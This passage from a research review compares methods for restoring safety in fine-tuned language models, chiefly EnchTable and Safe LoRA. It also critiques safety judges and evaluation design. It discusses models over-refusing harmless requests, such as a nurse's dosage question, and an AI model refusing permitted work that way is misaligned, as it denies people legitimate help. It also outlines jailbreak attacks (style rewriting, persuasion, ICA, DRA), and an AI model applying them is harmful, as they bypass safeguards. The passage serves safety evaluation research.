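| RESTA | 0.020 / 0.616 | 0.042 / 0.443 | 0.233 / 0.617 |
| TSVM | 0.014 / 0.619 | 0.001 / 0.450 | 0.239 / 0.627 |
| TIES | 0.882 / 0.628 | 0.853 / 0.579 | 0.547 / 0.711 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 0.049 / 0.555 | 0.590 / 0.029 | 0.040 / 0.567 |
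| Model Stock | 0.054 / 0.555 | 0.599 / 0.026 | 0.038 / 0.567 |
| EnchTable, attention | 0.029 / 0.632 | 0.009 / 0.578 | 0.003 / 0.701 |
| EnchTable, FFN | 0.019 / 0.644 | 0.006 / 0.596 | 0.002 / 0.738 |
| EnchTable, both | 0.046 / 0.647 | 0.018 / 0.599 | 0.009 / 0.736 |

EnchTable's lead is clearest on maths and medicine. On maths, RESTA and TSVM removed nearly all the unsafe responses but reduced the model's accuracy by about a quarter, while TIES kept the accuracy but made the model less safe. On medicine, RESTA and TSVM raised the unsafe rate, and the edits that lowered it reduced accuracy by about 17 points. EnchTable's FFN variant lost almost no accuracy on either task. Sampling noise can't explain gaps this large, since even with only 500 test questions the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points.

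The code results are much closer. TSVM, RESTA and the FFN variant all have unsafe rates of 0.02 or less, so the choice between them depends on the coding scores. HumanEval has only 164 problems, of which the unrepaired model solved 114, the FFN variant 110 and TSVM 107. HumanEval Plus checks the same problems with stricter tests, so averaging the two scores doesn't double the sample. The FFN variant solved 101 problems under the stricter tests and TSVM solved 96. If we treat the results for these two methods as separate samples, they would have to differ by about 17 problems before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. A paired calculation might detect a smaller difference.

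EnchTable has three variants and each baseline has only one, which gives EnchTable some advantage because the paper can report whichever variant did best. The paper highlights the FFN variant on code and medicine and the combined variant on maths. The advantage is small here. With the attention variant throughout, EnchTable loses 3.6 points on medicine, but it still scores about 13 points higher on both maths and medicine than any baseline with an unsafe rate below 0.1.

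Editing both kinds of layer left all three models less safe than editing either kind alone. The combined edit may have been too strong, since the coding model's unsafe rate also rose when Wu and colleagues increased EnchTable's strength setting, β, beyond about 0.12.

Some of the printed averages for medicine don't match the four test results. The printed average for the unrepaired model is 0.083, but the mean of its four rates is 0.109. The recalculated means for Safe LoRA (0.054), Model Breadcrumbs (0.067) and Model Stock (0.065) are also higher than the printed averages. These errors make EnchTable's lead look slightly smaller than it was. Model Stock is the safest baseline by the printed averages, 3.6 points behind the FFN variant, but Safe LoRA is the safest by the recalculated ones, about 5 points behind.

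Small gains in utility deserve little weight. The FFN variant raised the maths model's GSM8K score from 0.778 to 0.793, but TIGER-Lab, which made the model, lists 0.852 for it without repair on its *MAmmoTH2* page. A different prompt or a later version of the model could explain the higher score. In either case, the gap between the two unrepaired scores is about five times the gain from the repair.

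### Other architectures and LoRA

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more models, using only EnchTable's attention variant because it takes less computation. Two were public models with other architectures, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. The team made the third by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on a set of coding conversations. All the utility scores are for coding.

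| Method | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.324 / 0.683 | 0.648 / 0.406 | 0.273 / 0.601 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.575 / 0.000 | 0.801 / 0.317 | 0.027 / 0.586 |
| RESTA | 0.056 / 0.662 | 0.645 / 0.406 | 0.276 / 0.601 |
| TSVM | 0.762 / 0.000 | 0.256 / 0.415 | 0.607 / 0.567 |
| TIES | 0.550 / 0.000 | 0.094 / 0.333 | 0.864 / 0.531 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 0.298 / 0.439 | 0.820 / 0.296 | 0.027 / 0.580 |
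| Model Stock | 0.277 / 0.433 | 0.815 / 0.302 | 0.028 / 0.558 |
| EnchTable, attention | 0.054 / 0.726 | 0.150 / 0.436 | 0.051 / 0.595 |

EnchTable and RESTA make Qwen about equally safe. With EnchTable, the model solved 122 HumanEval problems, compared with 110 with RESTA and 115 for the unrepaired model. At least part of the gain over the unrepaired model is probably luck, since there is no obvious reason why adding refusals should improve a model's programming.

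On Mistral, TIES had the lowest unsafe rate but reduced coding ability, while EnchTable slightly raised the coding score. EnchTable worked less well on Mistral than on the other models. After its repair, the model still gave unsafe responses to 30% of the CatQA questions, compared with 13% for TIES. Wu and colleagues don't report the unsafe rate of an aligned Mistral or Qwen model, so we can't tell how close either repair came to its target.

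Safe LoRA did better than EnchTable on the model tuned with LoRA, the kind of model it was designed for. Its average unsafe rate was 0.027, compared with 0.051 for EnchTable. Across the 4,710 prompts, Safe LoRA gave about 190 unsafe responses and EnchTable about 330, a difference far too large to be noise. EnchTable's rate is also above the safety threshold of 0.030 that Wu and colleagues set. But EnchTable solved 104 HumanEval problems to Safe LoRA's 101, and the two tied at 91 on HumanEval Plus. Wu and colleagues conclude that Safe LoRA balances safety and utility less effectively, but EnchTable's lead of three problems on one test and none on the other is weak support for that.

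Safe LoRA's result may have come from undoing most of the fine-tuning. The repaired model's unsafe rates on the four test sets were 0.068, 0.018, 0.000 and 0.023, close to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 0.070, 0.018, 0.005 and 0.029. The paper doesn't report a coding score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If that score was already near 0.59, Safe LoRA could have removed everything the model learned in fine-tuning and still scored well.

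### Half of the baseline runs failed

The two tables contain 36 runs of a baseline edit, six methods on six models. Sorting them by outcome gives a rather different picture from the averages:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Utility score fell to 0.03 or below | 6 |
| Model still worked, but its unsafe rate rose | 10 |
| Almost nothing changed | 2 |
| Unsafe rate fell and the model still worked | 18 |

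Safe LoRA, Model Breadcrumbs and Model Stock broke the maths model, and Safe LoRA, TSVM and TIES broke the Qwen model. Wu and colleagues examined the broken Qwen models' outputs. When asked about the time limit for reporting a loan shark, the TIES model wrote a run of nines followed by the same three letters over and over, and the Safe LoRA model wrote backslashes and a stray character code.

The judge still rated between 55% and 76% of these three models' responses unsafe. Gibberish can't help anyone commit a crime, so these rates mostly reflect how the judge handles garbled text. The unsafe rates of 58% to 60% for the three broken maths models may be equally meaningless, though Wu and colleagues show no examples of those models' output. We can't use any of these six runs to compare EnchTable with a working version of the same baseline.

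Other results suggest that the baselines ran with unsuitable settings. RESTA cut the Llama coding model's unsafe rate from 0.802 to 0.020, but on the Llama model tuned with LoRA it left both coding scores unchanged and moved the unsafe rate by no more than 0.003. It had just as little effect on Mistral. A vector that changed one Llama 3 model so much should have had some effect on the other. The vector or its strength may have differed between the runs.

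Safe LoRA, Model Breadcrumbs and Model Stock also gave nearly identical results on five of the six models, differing by no more than about 0.03 in either average. The three methods use very different rules, so similar results on one model could be a coincidence, but similar results on five suggest that the methods produced nearly the same weights. That could happen if each removed most of the fine-tuning update, leaving a model close to the one before fine-tuning.

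TIES made all four Llama models less safe, including the medical one, whose unsafe rate rose from 0.083 to 0.547, possibly because TIES deletes the smallest changes in each update. If the update is measured from the pre-trained model, it includes the changes from both Meta's safety training and the medical training, and TIES would delete part of both.

Wu and colleagues read these failures as evidence that the older methods don't generalise. That may be right, and EnchTable did work on all six models. But anyone using Safe LoRA on a coding model would notice that the model could no longer solve any problems, and would change the settings or give up. Wu and colleagues' published code runs EnchTable and the baseline merging methods from one script, which helps to keep the inputs consistent, although the same settings may not suit every model.

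### Models that may never have been safe

The starting unsafe rates of the three main models range from 0.083 to 0.802. Wu and colleagues attribute these rates to fine-tuning and say it can raise the unsafe rate by up to 0.772. That figure is the coding model's 0.802 minus Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 0.030, so it is correct only if the coding model's unsafe rate was also 0.030 before fine-tuning.

The model makers' own pages suggest otherwise. According to ajibawa-2023's *Code-Llama-3-8B*, the coding model was trained on "Llama-3-8B by Meta", the name of the pre-trained model without safety training. TIGER-Lab also names the original Llama 3 as the base of its maths model. Only the medical model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to ContactDoctor's *Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B* (2024).

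| Downstream model | Built on | Unsafe rate before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Pre-trained Llama 3 | 0.802 |
| Maths | Pre-trained Llama 3 | 0.471 |
| Medicine | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.083 |

So the coding and maths models probably had little safety to lose. EnchTable gave them refusals they had never learned, which is arguably harder than restoring weakened ones. This is also useful because many public models start from a pre-trained model. But these two results don't show how well EnchTable repairs safety that fine-tuning has damaged.

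The medical Llama model and the Llama model tuned with LoRA do test that. EnchTable was the best method on the medical model, though fine-tuning had raised its unsafe rate by only about five to eight points, depending on which average is correct. On the LoRA model, fine-tuning had raised the rate by 24 points, and Safe LoRA reversed more of that increase than EnchTable did.

The models' origins also make Safe LoRA's result on the coding model puzzling. Safe LoRA can't create refusals if the starting weights have none. Its unsafe rate of 0.048 therefore suggests that Wu and colleagues ran it as if the coding model had started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Shrinking the difference between those two models would make the coding model's answers safer and reduce its coding skill somewhat, which matches the table. Moving closer to Llama-3-8B-Instruct can't explain the collapse on maths, because that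 model can solve grade-school maths problems.

### Preference training on the coding model

Wu and colleagues also compared EnchTable with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. They trained the coding model with DPO on 20,000 samples from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The unsafe rates below are means of the paper's results on the four test sets.

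| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval Plus | Unsafe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 0.622 | 0.579 | 0.256 | 18,112 seconds |
| DPO with LoRA | 0.659 | 0.640 | 0.526 | 9,210 seconds |
| EnchTable, both kinds of layer | 0.665 | 0.628 | 0.046 | 395 seconds |

EnchTable is far safer than DPO and uses far less compute. DPO with full fine-tuning took about five hours on four GPUs, while EnchTable took 395 seconds on one. The paper doesn't make clear whether that time includes making the safety vector, but a company repairing many models with the same architecture would need to do that only once.

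EnchTable and DPO with LoRA effectively tied on HumanEval and HumanEval Plus. EnchTable solved 109 HumanEval problems and DPO with LoRA solved 108, while on HumanEval Plus EnchTable solved 103 and DPO with LoRA solved 105. The paper nevertheless states that EnchTable has better utility than both versions of DPO.

The safety gap is much too large to be noise, but it doesn't show that parameter edits beat safety training in general. Training on helpfulness preferences teaches a model little about refusing, and the coding model probably had no earlier safety training. Training on harmful questions paired with good refusals would be a stronger baseline, but it would have to be repeated for every downstream model, which safety transfer is supposed to avoid.

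### The comparison with inference-time methods

The comparison with SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder covers only coding. SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses its first few tokens, and Self-Reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The first two columns below are the averages Wu and colleagues report for these methods. The third is the mean of the four unsafe rates in the same row of their table.

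| Method | Utility score | Unsafe rate, printed | Unsafe rate, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.674 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.531 | 0.497 | 0.477 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.433 | 0.277 | 0.264 |
| EnchTable, attention | 0.632 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The printed averages for both inference-time methods are slightly too high. Weighting the test sets by size doesn't explain this, since it gives 0.454 for SafeDecoding and 0.269 for Self-Reminder. The errors are small compared with EnchTable's lead.

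A larger error understates how much the two methods help. The paper's text gives a starting unsafe rate of 0.631, but its main results give 0.802 for the unrepaired coding model. SafeDecoding's result on CatQA in the inference-time table is also 0.631, so someone probably copied the number from there by mistake. With 0.631 and the printed averages, SafeDecoding removes 21% of the unsafe responses and Self-Reminder removes 56%. With the correct starting rate and the recalculated averages, they remove 41% and 67%.

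The loss of coding ability is harder to explain. The model solved 114 of the 164 HumanEval problems without repair, 89 with SafeDecoding and 73 with Self-Reminder. Xie and colleagues, who proposed Self-Reminder, found that it barely changed most of ChatGPT's scores on ordinary language tasks. An instruction about responsible behaviour may interfere more with an 8-billion-parameter coding model, or the model may have refused some of the problems. SafeDecoding hardly lowered Vicuna's usefulness in its original tests, so a loss of 25 problems is surprising. Wu and colleagues describe each method only briefly, give no settings and don't examine the failed answers.

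The coding model also put these two methods at a disadvantage. Both rely on refusals that the model has already learned, so neither can help much with a model that never learned to refuse. EnchTable avoids this problem by transferring refusals from another model.

The medical model would have been a fairer test because it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and still refused most harmful requests. The coding result supports only the conclusion that safety transfer works better than these two methods on a model that rarely refuses on its own. Wu and colleagues attribute the methods' weakness to the fact that they don't change the weights, but the experiment doesn't rule out the choice of model as the cause.

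### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

EnchTable also made the three main models more resistant to jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues tried ten kinds of attack on each model. Eight rewrite 440 harmful instructions, three by changing the style (for example, into slang) and five by adding a persuasive argument, such as an appeal to expert authority. The ninth, ICA, first shows the model a harmful question with a compliant answer. The tenth, DRA, disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it, making up to 20 attempts.

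| Attack | Downstream models | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of style | Often above 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Misrepresentation (code and maths) | Above 0.8 | About 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

Misrepresentation is one of the persuasive attacks. On ICA and DRA, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct already did well, EnchTable brought the unsafe rate close to zero.

The results for ICA and DRA are weaker evidence because Wu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the response contained any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes ordinary phrases such as "However", "unable" and "do not", so a harmful answer with one caveat could count as safe. They used a judge model for the other eight attacks. They didn't run the jailbreaks on any of the eight baselines, so this experiment shows an improvement over the unrepaired models but doesn't rank the methods.

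EnchTable also made a model that writes out its reasoning safer. On the 200 questions of DangerousQA, it cut the unsafe rate of a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fine-tuned for Japanese from 0.628 to 0.120, well below the 0.285 measured for the model before fine-tuning. Scores on two Japanese language tasks changed by less than two points. This is useful evidence that EnchTable works beyond ordinary chat models, but there are again no baselines, and DangerousQA is the smallest of the four safety tests.

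In many of these tests, models repaired with EnchTable refused more often than the aligned model did. On the plain harmful prompts, the medical model with the FFN variant had an unsafe rate of 0.002, compared with 0.030 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the style of the prompts was changed, the repaired models had unsafe rates several times lower. This extra caution may also make them refuse some harmless requests, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is lethal in order to avoid giving it, or a programmer asking how an attack works in order to block it.

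Wu and colleagues used twelve datasets, one to make the safety vector and eleven for evaluation, and none of them tests over-refusal. The utility scores can't measure it either, because programming exercises, maths problems and medical exam questions rarely sound dangerous. XSTest would have been easy to add and particularly useful for comparing EnchTable with SafeDecoding, which refused most of the test's harmless prompts when Banerjee and colleagues ran it on Llama 2.

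### The case for EnchTable and the reviewers' concerns

Wu and colleagues argue for EnchTable mainly on the grounds of consistency. TSVM was safer than EnchTable on code and maths, TIES was safer on Mistral, and Safe LoRA was safer on the model tuned with LoRA, but each of them failed badly on some other model. EnchTable lowered the unsafe rate on all six models with one default configuration, and its attention variant never reduced utility by more than about four points. Someone who has to repair many different models would have good reason to prefer it to a method that does better on one model but badly damages another. EnchTable's lead might be smaller against well-run baselines, but the baselines' failures don't affect its own results on these models.

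EnchTable also needs little computing power, since one safety vector works for every model with the same architecture. Users with limited computing power can edit only the attention layers, which have about a quarter as many parameters as the FFN layers. Wu and colleagues have released their code and five repaired models, two for coding and three for medicine. Other researchers can test those five for over-refusal, but would have to rebuild the maths, Qwen and Mistral models.

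Wu and colleagues argue that EnchTable can be combined with inference-time methods, because it changes the weights while they change the prompt or the choice of tokens. Self-Reminder might work better on a model to which EnchTable has added refusals, but the paper doesn't test the combination. With Self-Reminder alone, the coding model solved 41 fewer HumanEval problems, and adding EnchTable might not recover them. A model with both methods could also refuse more harmless requests than a model with either one.

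The programme committee of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, citing strong improvements over existing baselines and "convincing robustness to jailbreaks". Its published meta-review lists two concerns. The first is the computation needed to find good settings. EnchTable took less than seven minutes in the comparison with DPO, but that doesn't include the time needed to try several strengths. The second is that the evaluation could include more tasks and more recent models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and name law and finance among the fields they would like to add.

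Li and colleagues' later study partly meets the request for newer models, since it covers Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. Its ranking also differs. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and a useful task, 68% to 99% of responses were safe with Safe LoRA, compared with 5% to 44% with EnchTable. Safe LoRA again reduced the models' skill, lowering one Llama model's score for summarising dialogues from 47 to 8.

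EnchTable's advantage over RESTA also nearly disappeared in Li and colleagues' tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the two methods' shares of safe responses differed by at most six percentage points. These models had been trained on deliberately harmful examples, which none of Wu and colleagues' comparisons included, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Li and colleagues then replaced RESTA's safety vector with their own trained patch and kept RESTA's simple addition. They measured safety on a model trained on harmful examples and task performance on a separate model trained to summarise dialogues, using the same strength for both. With its own vector, RESTA reached at most 74.4% safe responses, and at that strength the summary score was only 6.3. With the new patch, it reached 97.8% safe responses and a summary score of 46.3. EnchTable improved similarly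 with the patch, which suggests that the quality of the vector limited both methods more than the rule for adding it did.

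## Safe LoRA retested at matched task accuracy

Safe LoRA's results so far are contradictory. It beat EnchTable on a Llama model tuned with LoRA, but left a Qwen coding model unable to solve a single problem. Results are hard to compare, partly because each team picks its own fine-tuning settings, often without explaining why, and measures safety on whatever model results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, argue that researchers should choose the settings that give the best task performance. People fine-tune a model to improve it at a task and keep the version that performs best, so that version's safety is what matters.

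### Picking the version a user would keep

They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion. Each was trained separately on five datasets:

- GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems
- Science10k, multiple-choice science questions answered with reasoning
- ARC, school science questions answered with a single letter
- BoolQ, true-or-false questions about a passage
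- Alpaca15k, general instructions

The retest used four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset. The settings differed in rank and in the layers trained, and each was trained for five epochs (passes over the data) with a checkpoint saved after every epoch, giving 20 checkpoints per pairing to choose from. The retest repeated this procedure with Safe LoRA, which filters the fine-tuning update layer by layer.

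Each checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful prompts: 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 440 from SORRY-Bench, the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, and 500 more from BeaverTails that GPT-4o had classed as harmful in intent. Llama Guard 3 labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own judge model labelled whether it complied with the request. The unsafe rates below come from Llama Guard.

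The stopping point matters because unsafe rates generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy was generally highest at the end. A comparison after one epoch would therefore show more damage than most users would encounter. On maths, science and BoolQ, the most accurate LoRA checkpoint was safer than the original model in 5 of 12 pairings, and its unsafe rate was more than three points higher in only one.

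Results for public medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts and found lower violation rates in seven. The UltraMedical models were safer than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less safe.

### Results on maths and science

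Each cell in the table gives task accuracy and then the unsafe rate, both in per cent. The LoRA column always shows results for the most accurate LoRA checkpoint.

| Model and dataset | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.70 / 9.39 | 35.78 / 11.23 | 32.68 / 7.23 | 31.08 / 5.74 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94 / 5.11 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 49.73 / 2.50 |
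| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.70 / 27.01 | 72.78 / 8.46 | 79.08 / 6.94 | 78.09 / 6.59 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 44.43 / 6.80 | 76.80 / 7.03 | 81.58 / 5.86 | 70.96 / 5.11 |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.13 / 9.39 | 55.40 / 10.76 | 47.40 / 8.27 | 46.33 / 5.98 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.07 / 5.11 | 74.07 / 3.62 | 69.93 / 6.72 | 67.73 / 3.29 |
| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 29.47 / 27.01 | 75.27 / 14.15 | 76.80 / 8.31 | 76.80 / 8.31 |
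| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.73 / 6.80 | 77.73 / 5.71 | 75.93 / 9.74 | 67.80 / 6.57 |

For Llama-8B on GSM8K, Safe LoRA improved safety with little loss of accuracy. Its most accurate version solved 894 of 1,319 test problems, nine fewer than plain LoRA, and reduced the unsafe rate from 6.93% to 3.18%. That drop, measured on 1,840 prompts, is about five times its standard error.

On Qwen-8B with Science10k, plain LoRA left the model slightly safer than it started, so Safe LoRA had no lost safety to restore. The most accurate Safe LoRA version lost nearly two points of accuracy and had an unsafe rate of 9.74%, compared with 5.71% for plain LoRA. The safest version lost ten points of accuracy and was still no safer than plain LoRA.

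Qwen-4B on GSM8K improved on both measures. Accuracy rose from 72.78% to 79.08%, a gain of 83 problems that is well beyond chance. The drop in the unsafe rate from 8.46% to 6.94% is less certain because it is under twice its standard error if we treat the two results as separate samples. Plain LoRA had already lowered that rate from the original model's 27.01% to 8.46%.

Surprisingly, deleting part of what the model learned about maths made it better at maths. Plain LoRA may have changed this model too much. Safe LoRA's fast version shrinks updates, which could undo some of the excess. If so, a lower learning rate might work just as well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether Safe LoRA does more than a lower learning rate would.

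### Safest or most accurate

Whether Safe LoRA is safer than plain LoRA can depend on which checkpoint is used. At its safest checkpoint, Safe LoRA had a lower unsafe rate than plain LoRA in 15 of the 16 pairings. The pairings include ARC and BoolQ but not Alpaca15k, which has no simple right answers to score. At its most accurate checkpoint, Safe LoRA had a lower unsafe rate in 10 pairings, a higher rate in 4 and nearly the same rate in 2. On average, the safest checkpoints were 3.9 points less accurate than plain LoRA, and the most accurate ones were 0.5 points less accurate.

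Choosing a Safe LoRA checkpoint for safety alone can lose most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 22.5 points, but the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint kept only 3.8 points of that gain. Its unsafe rate was 0.7 points lower than that of the most accurate one, too small an improvement to justify the lost accuracy in a maths model.

But picking strictly by accuracy can let a few test questions decide whether Safe LoRA looks harmful or mildly helpful. On BoolQ, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of Llama-8B had an unsafe rate of 10.02%, against 7.78% for plain LoRA. The safest Safe LoRA version had an unsafe rate of 7.11% and answered only four fewer of the 1,600 test questions correctly, a difference far too small to tell the two models apart. It would be more sensible to treat checkpoints within about one percentage point of the best accuracy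 as tied and choose the safest, for both plain LoRA and Safe LoRA.

The published table has no row for plain LoRA's safest checkpoint. This gives Safe LoRA an advantage in the 15-of-16 figure, because the lowest of 20 noisy measurements tends to be low partly by luck. If all 20 checkpoints had a true unsafe rate of 7% and their measured rates varied independently, the lowest rate measured on 1,840 prompts would typically be about 5.9%. Three of the four reductions on BoolQ under the safest-checkpoint rule were 0.6 or 0.7 points, less than the 1.1-point drop in this example.

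Choosing each method's most accurate checkpoint also doesn't quite match the methods on accuracy. On Science10k, Llama-1B was eight points less accurate with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA, so a fair comparison would need a plain LoRA checkpoint eight points below its best. In nine pairings, the two accuracies were within about a point of each other. Safe LoRA was safer in five of those: Llama-8B on GSM8K and all four models on ARC. On BoolQ, it didn't change the unsafe rate for two models and raised it for the other two.

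### When a model answers everything with one letter

The largest apparent safety gains in the study are on ARC, and they are the hardest to believe. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without Safe LoRA on both ARC and BoolQ, so this table gives only the unsafe rates of the most accurate checkpoints.

| Model | Original | ARC, LoRA | ARC, Safe LoRA | BoolQ, LoRA | BoolQ, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
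| Llama-1B | 9.39% | 10.65% | 4.77% | 17.14% | 17.12% |
| Llama-8B | 5.11% | 6.51% | 5.17% | 7.78% | 10.02% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.01% | 48.74% | 5.75% | 5.18% | 5.21% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.80% | 35.76% | 18.62% | 7.10% | 8.16% |

After fine-tuning on a few thousand school science questions, Qwen-4B gave answers rated unsafe to nearly half of all harmful prompts, but this figure may overstate the harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses and found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ often answered safety prompts like exam questions, with a letter or a single word. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe.

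One prompt was a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. The original Llama-8B began with a refusal but then gave cleaning tips, which Llama Guard reasonably marked unsafe. After training on BoolQ, the model replied only "FALSE". Llama Guard also marked that reply unsafe, although it gave no help with hiding a crime.

An earlier test of the original Llama Guard suggests why. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) replaced the model's response with a single space. Llama Guard gave this blank response a 62% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, but only 29% when the prompt was unsafe, so its rating depended partly on the prompt. If the same is true of Llama Guard 3, it will tend to label replies with almost no content as unsafe in a safety test, where every prompt is harmful.

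A prompt's harmfulness is a poor predictor of whether the response is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompts and responses from seven models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

A little algebra shows how much damage this kind of error can do to a comparison. Let p be the true share of unsafe responses, t the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and f the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. The measured unsafe rate is then

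measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose two models each give unsafe responses 5% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those. The first model writes ordinary sentences, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe responses, so its measured rate is 6.4%. The second writes single letters, and the judge wrongly flags half of its safe responses, so its measured rate is 52%. If f, the share of safe responses wrongly flagged, is the same for both methods, judge error shrinks the difference between them but doesn't change their order. But when one method changes how the model writes, f changes too, and the order can be wrong.

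Qwen-4B's fall from 48.74% to 5.75% may not mean that the model refused more often. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that Safe LoRA reduced the incoherence on ARC and BoolQ, so the judge's false alarms may have disappeared because the model was writing coherent sentences again. The garbled baselines in Wu and colleagues' comparison raise the same doubt.

The error can also make the rate too low. Qwen-4B's rate after BoolQ training was 5.18%, far below the original model's, and this too could come from one-word replies that the judge happened to pass. Neither number is a reliable measure of safety.

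A separate label for degenerate output would help. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) instructs its judge to score responses from 1 (a full violation) to 5 (a clear refusal), and to give 0 to irrelevant, incoherent or missing ones. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) adds an "Uncertain" category and rewrites the judge's guidelines to stop useless responses, such as vague affirmations or repetitions of the prompt, from getting inflated harm scores.

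A paper that labels degenerate responses separately can report a range of unsafe rates. If 20 of 200 responses are harmful, 100 are degenerate and 80 are safe, the unsafe rate is 10% when degenerate responses count as safe and 60% when they count as unsafe. Among the coherent responses alone, it is 20%. No single rate is the right one, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the model has stopped working outside its task.

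Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety prompts to fit the task, for instance as multiple-choice questions for a model that answers in letters. This would test the model's risk in actual use. They cite work in which harmful requests rewritten as forced choices got past refusals, so a model that answers in letters isn't necessarily harmless.

### Perplexity as a measure of coherence

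To detect incoherent replies, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old and small language model. Perplexity is low when GPT-2 finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ log pᵢ)

Here m is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability GPT-2 assigns to token i. They recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores. For Qwen-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher unsafe rates, which fits their explanation of the judge's errors.

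Perplexity is a crude measure of text quality, though. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, computed it for 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. All were well written, but short passages often scored in the hundreds and longer ones much lower. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280, while repeating the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times lowered it from 412 to about 5.

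Repeated tokens can lower perplexity, which explains that last result. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.05 each have a perplexity of 20. If the model then adds 30 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 2.3, so the broken reply scores much better than the original one. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found the same problem with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and disregarded its perplexity results.

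In the retest, perplexity probably flagged the one-letter replies because they were short, but a sensible "No" would also score badly. A model that repeats itself endlessly, like some of Wu and colleagues' broken Qwen models, could pass as coherent, and so could one that answers every harmful prompt with fluent but irrelevant text. Someone has to read a sample of the responses, which is how this problem was found.

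### Refusing is not the same as being harmless

Incoherent output explains only some of the disagreements between judges. Models trained on Alpaca15k write normal prose, yet their compliance rate from SORRY-Bench's judge was generally higher than their unsafe rate from Llama Guard. The first judge measures whether a model complied with a request, and the second measures whether its response is harmful. A model can respond to a dubious request with general, harmless information, which a compliance judge may count as a failure when a harm judge doesn't.

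The two measures agreed better for larger models. For Llama-1B they often moved in opposite directions, with the unsafe rate falling between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose. Longer training could therefore appear to make this model safer or less safe, depending on which judge scored the same responses.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in an earlier study from the same institution, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a Google tool that scores how toxic a text would seem to a reader, from 0 to 1. When asked for political insults to use on a relative, a fine-tuned Llama model produced a bland remark about the economy. SORRY-Bench's judge counted this as compliance, but it scored only 0.04 for toxicity. Given the same prompt, a Mistral model listed crude insults and scored 0.90. In another case, a reply that scolded the user for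 a racist request counted as a refusal but still scored 0.55, probably because it repeated the user's language.

The choice of harmful prompts can change the conclusion even with a single judge. With Llama Guard as the judge, Llama-8B's unsafe rate after training on GSM8K was well below its original rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on the BeaverTails prompts selected for harmful intent. Both sets are meant to measure whether a model responds safely to harmful requests.

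One possible reason is that they contain different kinds of request. SORRY-Bench includes borderline matters such as unqualified medical or legal advice, while the selected BeaverTails prompts are supposed to be plainly malicious. Fine-tuning might make a model more careful with borderline requests and less careful with malicious ones. But the selection was imperfect, since the researchers' labels agreed with GPT-4o's on only 78 of the 100 prompts they checked. Seth and colleagues say they tested on several benchmarks because of similar differences between them.

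### How far to trust the judge

Judge models can make mistakes on ordinary prose too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models as safety judges. The judges compared pairs of responses to 576 prompts and, for each pair, chose the safer response or called a tie. Overall, they agreed with the majority of three human annotators 62% to 71% of the time.

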